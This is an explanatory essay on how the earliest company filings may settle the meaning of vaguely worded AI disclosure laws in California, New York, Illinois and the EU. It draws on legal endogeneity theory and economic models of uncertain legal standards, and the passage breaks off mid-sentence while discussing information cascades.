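# How the first companies to comply shape the meaning of vague AI disclosure rules

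## What do the AI disclosure laws require, and what do they leave open?

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish or file information without otherwise prescribing how the company acts. Securities, food-labelling and privacy law have relied on such rules for decades, and since 2024 legislators have extended them to artificial intelligence. California requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, video or audio, to describe their training data. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training content and adds separate safety duties for the largest models.

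Several of these duties rest on words that no legislature defined. California's data law requires "a high-level summary" of the training datasets, which might mean one paragraph or a forty-page inventory. Such a phrase is an open term, meaning that the statute imposes a duty but does not fix the level of detail. The first companies to meet the 1 January 2026 deadline had no official form, court ruling or earlier filing to follow. The first compliers, meaning the companies whose disclosures appear earliest, have to choose a reading, and every later company can see what they chose. Whether their choice becomes a de facto standard depends first on how much the statutes specify. A de facto standard is the level of disclosure that companies, lawyers and officials treat as sufficient.

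### California's training-data law

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, on 28 September 2024. The three-page data law covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, paid or free, if the system was released on or after 1 January 2022. It has no size threshold, so a small firm that materially changes the performance of somebody else's model by fine-tuning it has the same duty as the original developer. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity.

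The developer must post a training-data summary on its own website before each release and each substantial modification. The summary must address at least twelve items. Six require a description or a figure: the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets further the system's purpose, the number of data points, the types of data points, the period of collection, and the dates of first use. For the other six, the developer must state whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent; whether it bought or licensed them; whether they contain personal information; whether they contain aggregate consumer information; whether it cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose; and whether it used synthetic data, meaning artificial data generated from a real sample.

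A developer can meet the literal wording of most of the "whether" items with one word. For example, it can answer "yes" to the copyright item without identifying any work or rights holder. The descriptive items are also loose. The number of data points "may be in general ranges", and "sources or owners" could mean a list of named websites and publishers or a category such as public web pages. The list opens with "including, but not limited to", so developers must cover at least its twelve topics, but it sets no minimum level of detail for them.

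Conventus Law pointed out in a client alert that AB 2013 does not define "high-level", has no clause protecting trade secrets and sets no penalty. Anyone enforcing it would have to use a general statute such as California's Unfair Competition Law. Before the act took effect, lawyers described the disclosure duty differently. The law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote that developers must disclose "detailed information" about their datasets and interpreted "data" to include individual copyrighted works, whereas Conventus Law emphasized the term "high-level".

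The best clue to how much detail AB 2013 requires is in the Assembly's floor analysis, which is not part of the operative text. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the analysis described the aim as letting consumers compare competing systems and judge their confidence in them. A summary that would be equally true of any large language model fails that aim, but AB 2013 does not require summaries to be comparable.

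### The frontier safety laws

California's second law, SB 53, took effect on the day of the data law's deadline. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text, which defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Such a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

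SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statutory name for a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to safety incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no numerical standard for these descriptions, though it does set one for catastrophic risk. It defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident and through one of three listed routes, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

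SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a means of contact. Large developers must also include "summaries" of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement and other steps they took under the framework. A developer can meet the reporting requirement by putting all this in a system card, the report companies already publish with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

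Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 has explicit rules for withholding information. A developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish its transparency report faces no fine under the act.

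New York and Illinois adopted most of this text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in force from 1 January 2027, lists the same ten topics but requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster called New York's and California's framework duties identical. They may be identical in practice, but a New York official who finds a framework thin can cite the words "in detail", which California's law lacks. New York also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

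Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law on 6 July 2026, as Wilson Sonsini reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's softer verb, "approaches", and adds an annual independent audit. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework it does not yet require, presumably the one they wrote for California in most cases. The Act also uses the phrase "high-level summary" for the audit findings, but the wording matters less there because the developer must also publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which readers can compare with the summary.

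Because state laws overlap, early compliance practices in California can carry over to other states. A developer that has settled on a format for one state has little reason to draft another for the next. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described a common regulatory model emerging among the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found signs of consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

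### The EU duties

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

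On its own, "sufficiently detailed" is no clearer than "high-level", but the European provider has to follow an official template that sets the fields of the summary.

| Law | Applies from | Main public document | Wording on detail | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Training-data summary | "high-level summary" | None in the act |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report | "describes how"; "summaries" | $1 million per violation |
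| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; transparency report | "describes in detail"; "summaries" | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | As California, plus audit report | "describes how"; "high-level summary" of the audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025 | Training-data summary | "sufficiently detailed summary", on a template | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

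### The threat of federal pre-emption

The three American states are legislating under threat of pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to strike it out. President Trump ordered a crackdown on state AI regulation that December, and The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) judged California the hardest hit. In June 2026, Alexandra Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported on a bipartisan House proposal. Three months later, Alina Maria Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

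The dispute was unresolved at the end of November, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that neither a president nor an agency could remove these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empts the state laws before any court or agency has interpreted their open terms, the companies' disclosures will be the only interpretation those terms ever receive.

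### Rules, standards and the kinds of open term

Legal theorists describe the choice between fixing a term and leaving it open as a choice between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, gave this distinction its usual economic form in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his account, lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while a court or official fixes the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. A limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to decide the answers in advance, but standards take more work to follow and enforce because each driver and each judge has to decide them again. Rules therefore tend to suit conduct that recurs often in much the same form, and standards tend to suit conduct that is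 rare or varied.

The AI disclosure laws mix rules and standards, in Kaplow's sense of the terms. AB 2013 sets its deadline and twelve headings by rule but leaves the depth of each answer to a standard. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that a rule would suit depth better, because the act covers every public generative system from a developer of any size. The same question about depth keeps recurring, and one definition would have saved many lawyers the work of answering it. A standard is easier to justify in SB 53, which covers only a few companies whose models and risks change from year to year. But Kaplow's account assumes that somebody eventually applies the standard. Until a court or an agency does, the companies that published are the only ones who have had to decide what "high-level" means.

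Some of the open terms ("high-level", "summaries", "in detail", "sufficiently detailed") leave unsettled how much detail a disclosure must give. An outsider can see their effect by comparing two disclosures.

Other open questions concern coverage, meaning which datasets, models and updates a disclosure has to include. AB 2013 leaves the developer to decide what counts as one dataset and whether an update "materially changes" the system. SB 53 goes further by requiring the developer to explain, in its own framework, how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Gaps in coverage are harder to detect than thin detail, because the document may not show that a dataset or model update was left out.

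The remaining terms concern the quality of the practice behind the disclosure. A framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its mitigations, but SB 53 has no test of adequacy. It must also describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", a standard based on what the industry already does. A company could meet New York's "in detail" requirement with a long, truthful account of a weak safety programme.

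### Why legislators left the terms open

In SB 53's findings, the legislature gives one reason for leaving details open, which is that the frontier is "rapidly evolving" and the law has to keep up. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers, but this review does not extend to how detailed a framework must be. The legislature also notes that not all developers report consistently and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the act prescribes no common format for the framework or the risk summaries.

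Trade secrets are a more likely explanation for the wording of AB 2013, though the act does not give a reason. Because the act has no redaction clause, "high-level" is the only phrase in it that lets a developer hold back commercially sensitive detail. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, already referred to "high-level summaries" when the bill still covered AI systems in general. By September the legislature had narrowed the bill to generative AI and kept the phrase.

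Political compromise shaped the frontier laws. Newsom vetoed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the next year's bills in California, New York and Michigan moved away from some of its most contested provisions, including liability for developers, although New York's bill would still have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Transparency was easier to agree on, and the Illinois House passed its version 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

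When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's first RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). To fix this, she signed a revised act on 27 March 2026 that was aligned with California's. Yet the original bill had set one specific standard of detail that the final act omits. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that developers would have had to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. That duty covered internal records rather than publication, but it gave "enough detail" a meaning that somebody could check.

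## How can companies' practice become the meaning of a law?

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about three decades studying how companies interpret vague laws and what happens to those interpretations, mostly in American employment law. Her theory, legal endogeneity, holds that organisations come to shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them. The name contrasts with "exogenous" law, which comes to companies from outside with its meaning already settled. In Edelman's account, companies work out a response to an unclear law, the response becomes common, and courts then treat it as a sign of compliance.

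### From unclear law to accepted practice

Edelman's main example begins with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress did not list the steps an employer could take to show that it had complied. No federal employment discrimination statute required a particular office, written policy or grievance procedure (a formal way to contest a decision within the company).

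Personnel managers and employment lawyers responded to the civil rights laws by setting up equal-opportunity offices, writing anti-discrimination policies and creating grievance procedures that resembled small courts. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced the spread of grievance procedures for non-union employees. She argued that employers adopted formal procedures because the laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. This pressure was strongest on large organisations, those close to the public sphere and those with a separate personnel department. The first companies to comply may therefore be unusual in having more to lose from bad publicity and more staff to draft a response.

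The practice then spread through advisers and imitation. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999), a case study of grievance procedures, describes them as a "rational myth", a widely shared story that some measure is the sensible answer to a legal problem. Personnel professionals promoted the procedures as protection against lawsuits, and employers adopted them to save costs and to symbolise compliance. Courts later widened their idea of fair treatment to include the procedures, so employers that had them gained the better defence that personnel professionals had promised. In 1998, thirty-four years after the Act, the Supreme Court confirmed this for harassment claims in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, which made a device Congress never asked for part of the legal test. An employer can now defeat some claims by showing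 that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure.

Managers also restated the purpose of anti-discrimination law in their own terms. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how companies recast anti-discrimination policy as "diversity management", which covered differences in dress style as well as race. They treated racism and sexism as personality conflicts or failures of communication. Lawyers reassured clients that the right structures would protect them from liability. A manager who follows such advice will ask whether the company could defend a decision, which is a different question from whether the decision was discriminatory.

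Edelman calls it symbolic compliance when a company adopts the visible structures that a law seems to call for without achieving the law's purpose. One example is an equal-opportunity officer with no authority to change hiring decisions. The people who create compliance structures may believe in them, and some of the structures do reduce discrimination.

Courts are the last step in this process. Most federal judges have held leadership posts in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, so they are already familiar with how managers think about compliance when they become judges. Employers' lawyers then argue to them that a company's policy is evidence of fair treatment. Once a judge accepts this, advisers can cite the opinion to the next client, and the practice spreads further.

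### The evidence from federal court opinions

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), tested the judicial stage on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth case from 34,578 district court opinions and 16,604 opinions of the circuit courts, which hear appeals, in the legal database Westlaw. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded whether the judge mentioned each of forty-five types of workplace structure, considered it relevant to the question of discrimination, and deferred to it. A judge deferred by inferring from the structure that the employer had not discriminated, without any real scrutiny of whether the structure worked.

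*Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984) is an example of this deference. An appeal court overturned a finding of race discrimination and pointed out that the plaintiff had never used the hospital's grievance procedure to contest his dismissal. The personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The researchers did not count *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) as deference. The company said it had refused to promote a married woman because of its anti-nepotism policy. The court checked whether the employer followed that policy, found that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman.

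Deference grew as the structures became common. Krieger and colleagues reanalysed the same opinions and found deference in 20 to 30 per cent of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In circuit court opinions, they found none before 1980 and almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. The early zero deserves less weight than the later rise because the sample cannot include many appeal rulings from before 1980. Its average opinion dates from 1990, and only a third of its opinions come from circuit courts.

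According to Edelman and colleagues, judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs "lack clout". They also deferred more when the legal claim depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive. A judge who has to guess at that motive may take a grievance procedure as a clue, because the procedure is visible.

In the 2015 analysis, the plaintiff's odds of winning at least a partial victory were about two-thirds lower for each structure the judge deferred to, after adjustment for the type of claim, the court, the year and other factors. When the judge examined a structure and found it adequate, the odds were about 70 per cent lower. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved. The link between deference and plaintiffs' losses was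 stronger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour plaintiffs.

These figures do not establish that deference caused the losses. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the policy to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues acknowledged that written opinions cannot settle this, but gave two reasons to doubt that it explains the whole association between deference and losses. If conservative judges were looking for excuses, controlling for ideology should have weakened the association, and it did not. The association was also just as strong in 450 opinions where employers asked to win without a trial on claims of intentional discrimination. Judges deciding such requests may not draw inferences in the employer's favour, but they do so when they infer fairness from a policy. Krieger and colleagues concluded that many judges do not notice they are making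 an inference.

### Lemon laws in California and Vermont

The employment opinions all come from one court system, so we cannot tell from them whether a different institution would have resisted the employers' reading. The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh found a contrast in lemon laws, which all fifty states passed in the 1970s and 1980s to protect buyers of defective cars. Under these laws, a buyer who had given the manufacturer a reasonable number of chances to fix the car could sue for a refund or a replacement, attorneys' fees and sometimes a civil penalty (Talesh 2015).

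Carmakers responded by creating their own forums for resolving disputes. *The Privatization of Public Legal Rights* (Talesh, 2009) traces what happened in California, using case law and more than 35 years of legislative history. The legislature and the courts wrote the forums into statutes and rulings, and made consumers' rights depend largely on trying a manufacturer-sponsored forum first. Arbitrators in these forums could order one more repair attempt but could not award attorneys' fees or civil penalties. Company practice influenced the law more than it had in the employment cases, because legislators put it into statute.

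Vermont set up a state-run forum. Outside organisations ran California's forums, which depended on manufacturers for funding. Talesh interviewed participants and sat in on arbitrator training in both states, and concluded in 2012 that the two designs led to different meanings for substantially similar laws. Talesh later reported that the records of whether consumers or manufacturers won also "significantly diverge" between the two systems.

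A comparison of two states is a small test, and the states did not choose their designs at random. Talesh reviewed twenty-five years of legislative history, interviewed people who had drafted both laws, and found different political alliances behind them, as the consumer group Public Citizen reported in *How Private Organizations Influence the Content and Meaning of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Whatever made Vermont's legislators prefer a state forum may also have made its officials friendlier to consumers, and Talesh wrote that his data could not establish a causal relationship. Still, his comparison is evidence against the claim that companies inevitably capture the meaning of a law, because manufacturers in Vermont faced a similar statute and did not get their own forum.

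### When common practice deserves deference

Judges are sometimes right to rely on common practice. Companies may know more than legislators about what works, and if most of them have settled on the same method, that is some evidence in its favour. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case, tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have helped them avoid. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs' owner at fault because a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. Under this approach, custom counts as evidence, but the judge must still decide whether the custom is good enough.

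The 35 per cent figure from Edelman's studies measures how often judges credited procedures without examining them, not how often they decided wrongly. A judge who credited an excellent grievance procedure without examining it would count as deferring, while one who briefly examined a poor procedure and approved it usually would not.

To show that the deference was misplaced, researchers need separate evidence about whether the structures worked. Krieger and colleagues relied on research by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), who compared the effects of different corporate programmes. Agreements with federal officials that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion raised the numbers of women and minority managers, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. A judge would therefore have to examine a common practice to know whether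 it deserved credit.

Disclosures are easier to check than grievance procedures in that anyone can read a training-data summary, while a grievance procedure operates out of sight. The California Assembly's analysis of AB 2013 gives the aim as letting consumers compare AI systems, and a reader can judge whether a summary allows that. Outsiders can therefore tell a useful convention from an empty one without waiting for a court. Safety frameworks are harder to check, because a reader can judge how much a framework describes but not whether the company follows it.

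### A common standard or a low one?

Legal endogeneity better explains why companies converge on a standard than how demanding that standard is. Imitation could produce either a high or a low standard. If the first company to comply published a forty-page inventory of its datasets and everyone copied it, an inventory of that length would become the de facto standard.

The shift towards managing legal risk tends to lower the standard of disclosure, because a manager who wants to avoid liability has a reason to stop at whatever seems likely to satisfy a court. Cost explains the same behaviour more simply, without involving professions or judges, since detailed disclosure is expensive and may help competitors. Edelman's theory adds a reason for a low standard to last. Once courts and advisers have accepted a practice, a company that does more gets no legal credit for it, and an official who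 wants more has to argue against what companies already do. In employment, the spread of formal procedures slowed after 1980, when federal pressure on employers eased, but it did not reverse.

The employment record also suggests that weak compliance can look impressive. Employers built offices and procedures that no statute required, but these fell short in what they achieved. Ari Waldman, a law professor who applied the theory to corporate privacy programmes, was likewise concerned about the gap between paperwork and protection. The length of an AI disclosure is therefore a poor measure of how well a company has complied. A summary could address all twelve of AB 2013's items at length without describing any dataset that a reader could recognise.

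### What would count against the theory

Krieger and colleagues argued that the link between deference and employer victories supports legal endogeneity whichever way the causation runs, because a body of such opinions encourages employers to rely on weak structures. That is a fair point about how courts influence companies. It is less persuasive as evidence that judges learned their view of compliance from companies, since the link is consistent with both directions of causation.

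A rival explanation is that judges trust grievance procedures because they resemble due process, with complaints, hearings and appeals, regardless of how many employers have them. The stronger association among liberal judges fits this explanation too, and the authors suggested that such judges may be more impressed by "the trappings of due process". Timing is the best way to tell the two explanations apart. If judges simply liked court-like procedures, they should have given weight to them from the start, whereas Edelman's theory requires the practice to become common first. The rise in deference after 1980 favours Edelman's theory, but the early record is too thin to be conclusive.

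The theory would be weaker for AI disclosure if companies' disclosures still differed widely after several rounds of filing, or if later companies kept adding detail without official pressure. It would also be weaker if companies converged only after an agency had defined the vague term, because the agency would then have supplied the meaning. If courts and officials regularly examined the common practice and rejected it, the last stage would have failed even though the earlier ones had occurred.

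A lack of supportive court rulings so far is weak evidence either way. In the sample of employment cases, appeal courts began to defer to companies' practices about sixteen years after the Civil Rights Act, and California's AI disclosure laws have applied for less than a year. The stages before cases reach court can move faster, because a company can copy a rival's web page in an afternoon.

### Four observable signs

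Each stage of the process should leave evidence that outsiders can check.

1. Later filings copy earlier ones. Matching headings prove little when a statute dictates the topics. Shared wording that the statute does not supply is better evidence, as are shared omissions and the same choice where the law allows several, such as naming categories of sources instead of the sources themselves. Dates matter, and so does a common adviser, since two clients of one law firm could publish similar text without either having read the other's.

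2. Advisers cite them. The sign is a law firm, consultant or auditor directing clients to a named company's disclosure as a model, or telling them that a certain level of detail is now normal in the market. Advice drawn only from the statute does not count, even if it recommends the same thing.

3. Officials accept them. An agency's silence is ambiguous, because its staff may not have read the filings or may lack the power to act. Guidance that adopts a company's format would be much stronger evidence, and so would an inquiry that ends with officials declaring a filing sufficient. Legislators belong here too, as California's treatment of the carmakers' forums shows.

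4. Courts rely on them. The coding scheme from the employment studies works well for this. A judge may mention other companies' disclosures, or may treat them as relevant to what an open term means, and neither amounts to deference. Deference would be a ruling that a summary complies because it resembles what other developers publish, from a judge who never asked whether any of those summaries gives readers what the legislature intended.

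## Does vague wording make companies disclose less or more?

Legal endogeneity theory leaves open whether the common standard will be high or low. Economists start before that standard forms, with a single company that is unsure how much a law requires. It can publish more than it thinks necessary, to protect itself against a hostile official or judge. Or it can publish little and hope nobody objects. Either choice can be rational, depending on the penalty, the drawbacks of giving more detail, and what other companies have already done.

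### The cost of an uncertain standard

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, models a company that must act before it knows how much a court will require. In the model, uncertainty has two opposite effects. The company might escape punishment even if it does too little, which weakens its reason to comply. But each extra step it takes lowers the chance that a court will hold it liable, which can make it worth doing more than the law requires. Calfee and Craswell followed the working paper with a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

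The simplest version has a fixed fine, K. If a company gains B(x) from conduct x, and F(x) is the probability that the court's standard turns out stricter than x, the company chooses the x that maximises B(x) − K·F(x). For disclosure, it is easier to write the same idea as a cost:

*expected cost = own cost of the disclosure + (chance that an official or court finds it inadequate × penalty)*

The company's own cost includes drafting the disclosure and any losses from revealing information to competitors or to people with grounds to sue. To minimise the sum of this cost and the expected penalty, a company adds detail as long as doing so reduces the expected penalty by more than it adds to the cost. A large penalty therefore does little to encourage disclosure if more detail barely changes the chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell express this in a formula for the ideal fixed fine, which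 equals the extra harm from slightly worse conduct divided by the resulting increase in the probability of punishment.

Even when the standards courts might apply are spread evenly around the ideal level, the effects of excessive strictness and leniency generally don't cancel out. Companies over-comply if the penalty for a narrow miss is large and under-comply if it is small. Risk aversion adds to over-compliance. If the penalty starts at zero for a trivial breach and rises only with the extra harm, a risk-neutral company never over-complies in this model. An agency that only told companies to add the missing lines would come close to that case.

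Uncertainty can also hurt companies. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that it makes a regulator's disapproval more likely, and that companies cannot fully offset this by adjusting their effort. They use this to explain why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. This reasoning depends on the regulator's disapproval having consequences for the company. AB 2013 contains no penalty, so a developer has less reason to ask what "high-level" means.

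### Copyright licensing, where caution raised the standard

In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), James Gibson, a law professor at the University of Richmond, described how uncertainty makes legal expectations stricter in copyright. American law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", but its limits are hard to predict. Gibson imagines a user who has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fair-use case but buys a licence anyway, because losing could mean an injunction that halts the project and damages far above the licence fee. Others do the same, and by the third year there is a regular market in such licences. Courts count an existing market against fair use, so by the fourth year the chance of winning has dropped to about 20 per cent, without any change to the statute.

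Those odds are hypothetical, but film-makers do face pressure to license. They need insurers and distributors, who want to avoid any lawsuit, even one the film-maker would win. Gibson cites a film that reportedly cost $218 to make and needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it.

Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, turned this into a general model with two conditions. The law must take its content from what people do, and people must consistently do more, or consistently do less, than it requires. He illustrates it with a speed limit that adjusts to the average speed of recent traffic. If tickets are costly and speeding gains little, cautious drivers pull the limit down. If police rarely issue tickets, impatient drivers push it up. With a mix of cautious and impatient drivers, the limit may not drift.

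Gibson's main example was medicine, where doctors order extra tests to avoid negligence claims and courts then treat those tests as ordinary care. The American Law Institute has since tried to weaken that link with its 2024 restatement of malpractice law, which lets customary practice inform the standard of care without determining it, according to *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a chapter on the University of Nevada, Las Vegas law school's website.

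SB 53 partly meets Gibson's first condition, because it requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". AB 2013 does not refer to industry practice, so its meaning would change only if courts or officials chose to accept what companies commonly publish.

The upward push in copyright also depends on conditions that disclosure law mostly lacks. Rights holders can sue for large sums. They also have good reason to advertise the licences they sell, while people who copy without a licence keep quiet, so the visible record makes practice look more cautious than it is. Disclosures are all public, so anyone can see when a thin one goes unchallenged. Moreover, the same fear of copyright suits that leads a film-maker to buy a licence may lead an AI developer to name fewer of the works it trained on.

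In *Rights Accretion Redux*, Gibson (2020) revised two parts of his argument. He concluded that risk aversion was not essential to it, since legal fees alone can make a licence the cheaper choice, and that he had been too pessimistic about users' ability to organise. Documentary film-makers had published a joint statement of best practices in fair use in 2005 and persuaded their insurers to accept it. AI developers could likewise agree on a level of disclosure, although nothing in the example suggests they would choose a high one.

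### Would good companies disclose anyway?

According to the "unravelling" argument, a disclosure rule should hardly be necessary. Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10, and buyers cannot observe quality but know that each seller could prove it at no cost. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the seller with a 10 gains by proving it. Buyers then assume that the remaining nine average 5, so the seller with a 9 proves it too. This continues until only the seller with a 1 is left, with nothing to gain from disclosing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently started this line of research in 1981, according to Hotz and Xiao. If the argument held for AI, the best developers would publish in full regardless of what "high-level" means, and the rest would follow.

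The chain of disclosure stops early if proof is expensive. For example, proof might cost a seller the equivalent of two points of quality. Once the top five sellers have disclosed, buyers assume that the others average 3. The seller with a 5 would net 3 by proving it, the same as by staying silent, so the bottom half has no reason to disclose. The argument also assumes that buyers notice silence, treat it as bad news and agree on what counts as quality.

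Even when disclosure is free, firms may choose not to disclose. *Strategic information disclosure* (2011), by Hotz and Xiao, considers products that differ in several ways and customers who want different things. Better-informed customers may become more sensitive to price, which forces competing firms to cut prices and leaves even a high-quality firm worse off after disclosing. This problem is familiar in the research. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), a review by Dranove and Jin, examines why sellers don't disclose voluntarily and whether governments should therefore require them to.

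The unravelling argument fits training data poorly. The people most interested in a list of sources may be rights holders looking for their own work, so a developer with excellent data can still have good reason to hide it, and customers cannot infer much about quality from a thin summary. A disclosure rule may even make quality harder to judge, because once every company has published something, one that would otherwise have stayed silent can publish a vague page without standing out. The argument fits safety frameworks better, since a developer with a strong programme may gain trust by describing it.

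### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The penalty for an inadequate disclosure is 12. A low-detail disclosure costs the company 1 and carries a 50 per cent chance that an official or court will find it inadequate. A medium-detail disclosure costs 4 and carries a 10 per cent chance, while a full-detail disclosure costs 10 and carries no risk. A typical company minimises its expected cost by choosing medium detail.

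A leading developer faces copyright suits, and medium detail would give its opponents evidence. Medium detail costs this company 8 and full detail at least 10, while the other figures stay the same, so it chooses low detail.

| Situation | Low | Medium | Full | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical company, before anyone has filed | 1 + 6 = 7 | 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 | 10 | Medium |
| Leader facing copyright suits, before anyone has filed | 1 + 6 = 7 | 8 + 1.2 = 9.2 | 10 or more | Low |
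| Typical company, after the leader's low filing goes unpunished | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 | 4 + 0.36 = 4.36 | 10 | Low |
| Typical company, after a medium first filing | 1 + 8.4 = 9.4 | 4 + 0.24 = 4.24 | 10 | Medium |

If the leader files first and nobody acts against it, other companies lower their estimates of the risk to 15 per cent for low detail and 3 per cent for medium. The typical company then switches to low detail, even though its own costs and the penalty haven't changed.

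Medium detail costs the typical company 3 more than low detail, a quarter of the penalty, so it is worth paying for only if it cuts the risk of a penalty by more than 25 percentage points. It cut the risk by 40 points before anyone filed, but by only 12 after the leader's filing. The penalty would now have to exceed 25 to make medium detail the better choice, up from 7.5 at the start.

If the first company to file instead gives medium detail, a low-detail disclosure looks deficient by comparison. If the risk for low then rises to 70 per cent and the risk for medium falls to 2 per cent, the typical company stays at medium. The leader with the copyright suits does too, because medium now costs it 8.24 and low costs it 9.4. The order of filing can therefore change what every company publishes, including the one with the most to hide.

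The example depends heavily on the assumed fall from 50 to 15 per cent. A year without enforcement may not justify a drop that large, because official silence is ambiguous.

### Why the first filing carries so much weight

Companies may copy a first filing because they think the company that wrote it knew something they don't. Economists call the extreme case an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and follow those who chose before them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with people who choose in turn whether to adopt something. Each has one piece of private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. If the first two adopt, the third does best to adopt as well, even if her own evidence points the other way. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from her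 choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after.

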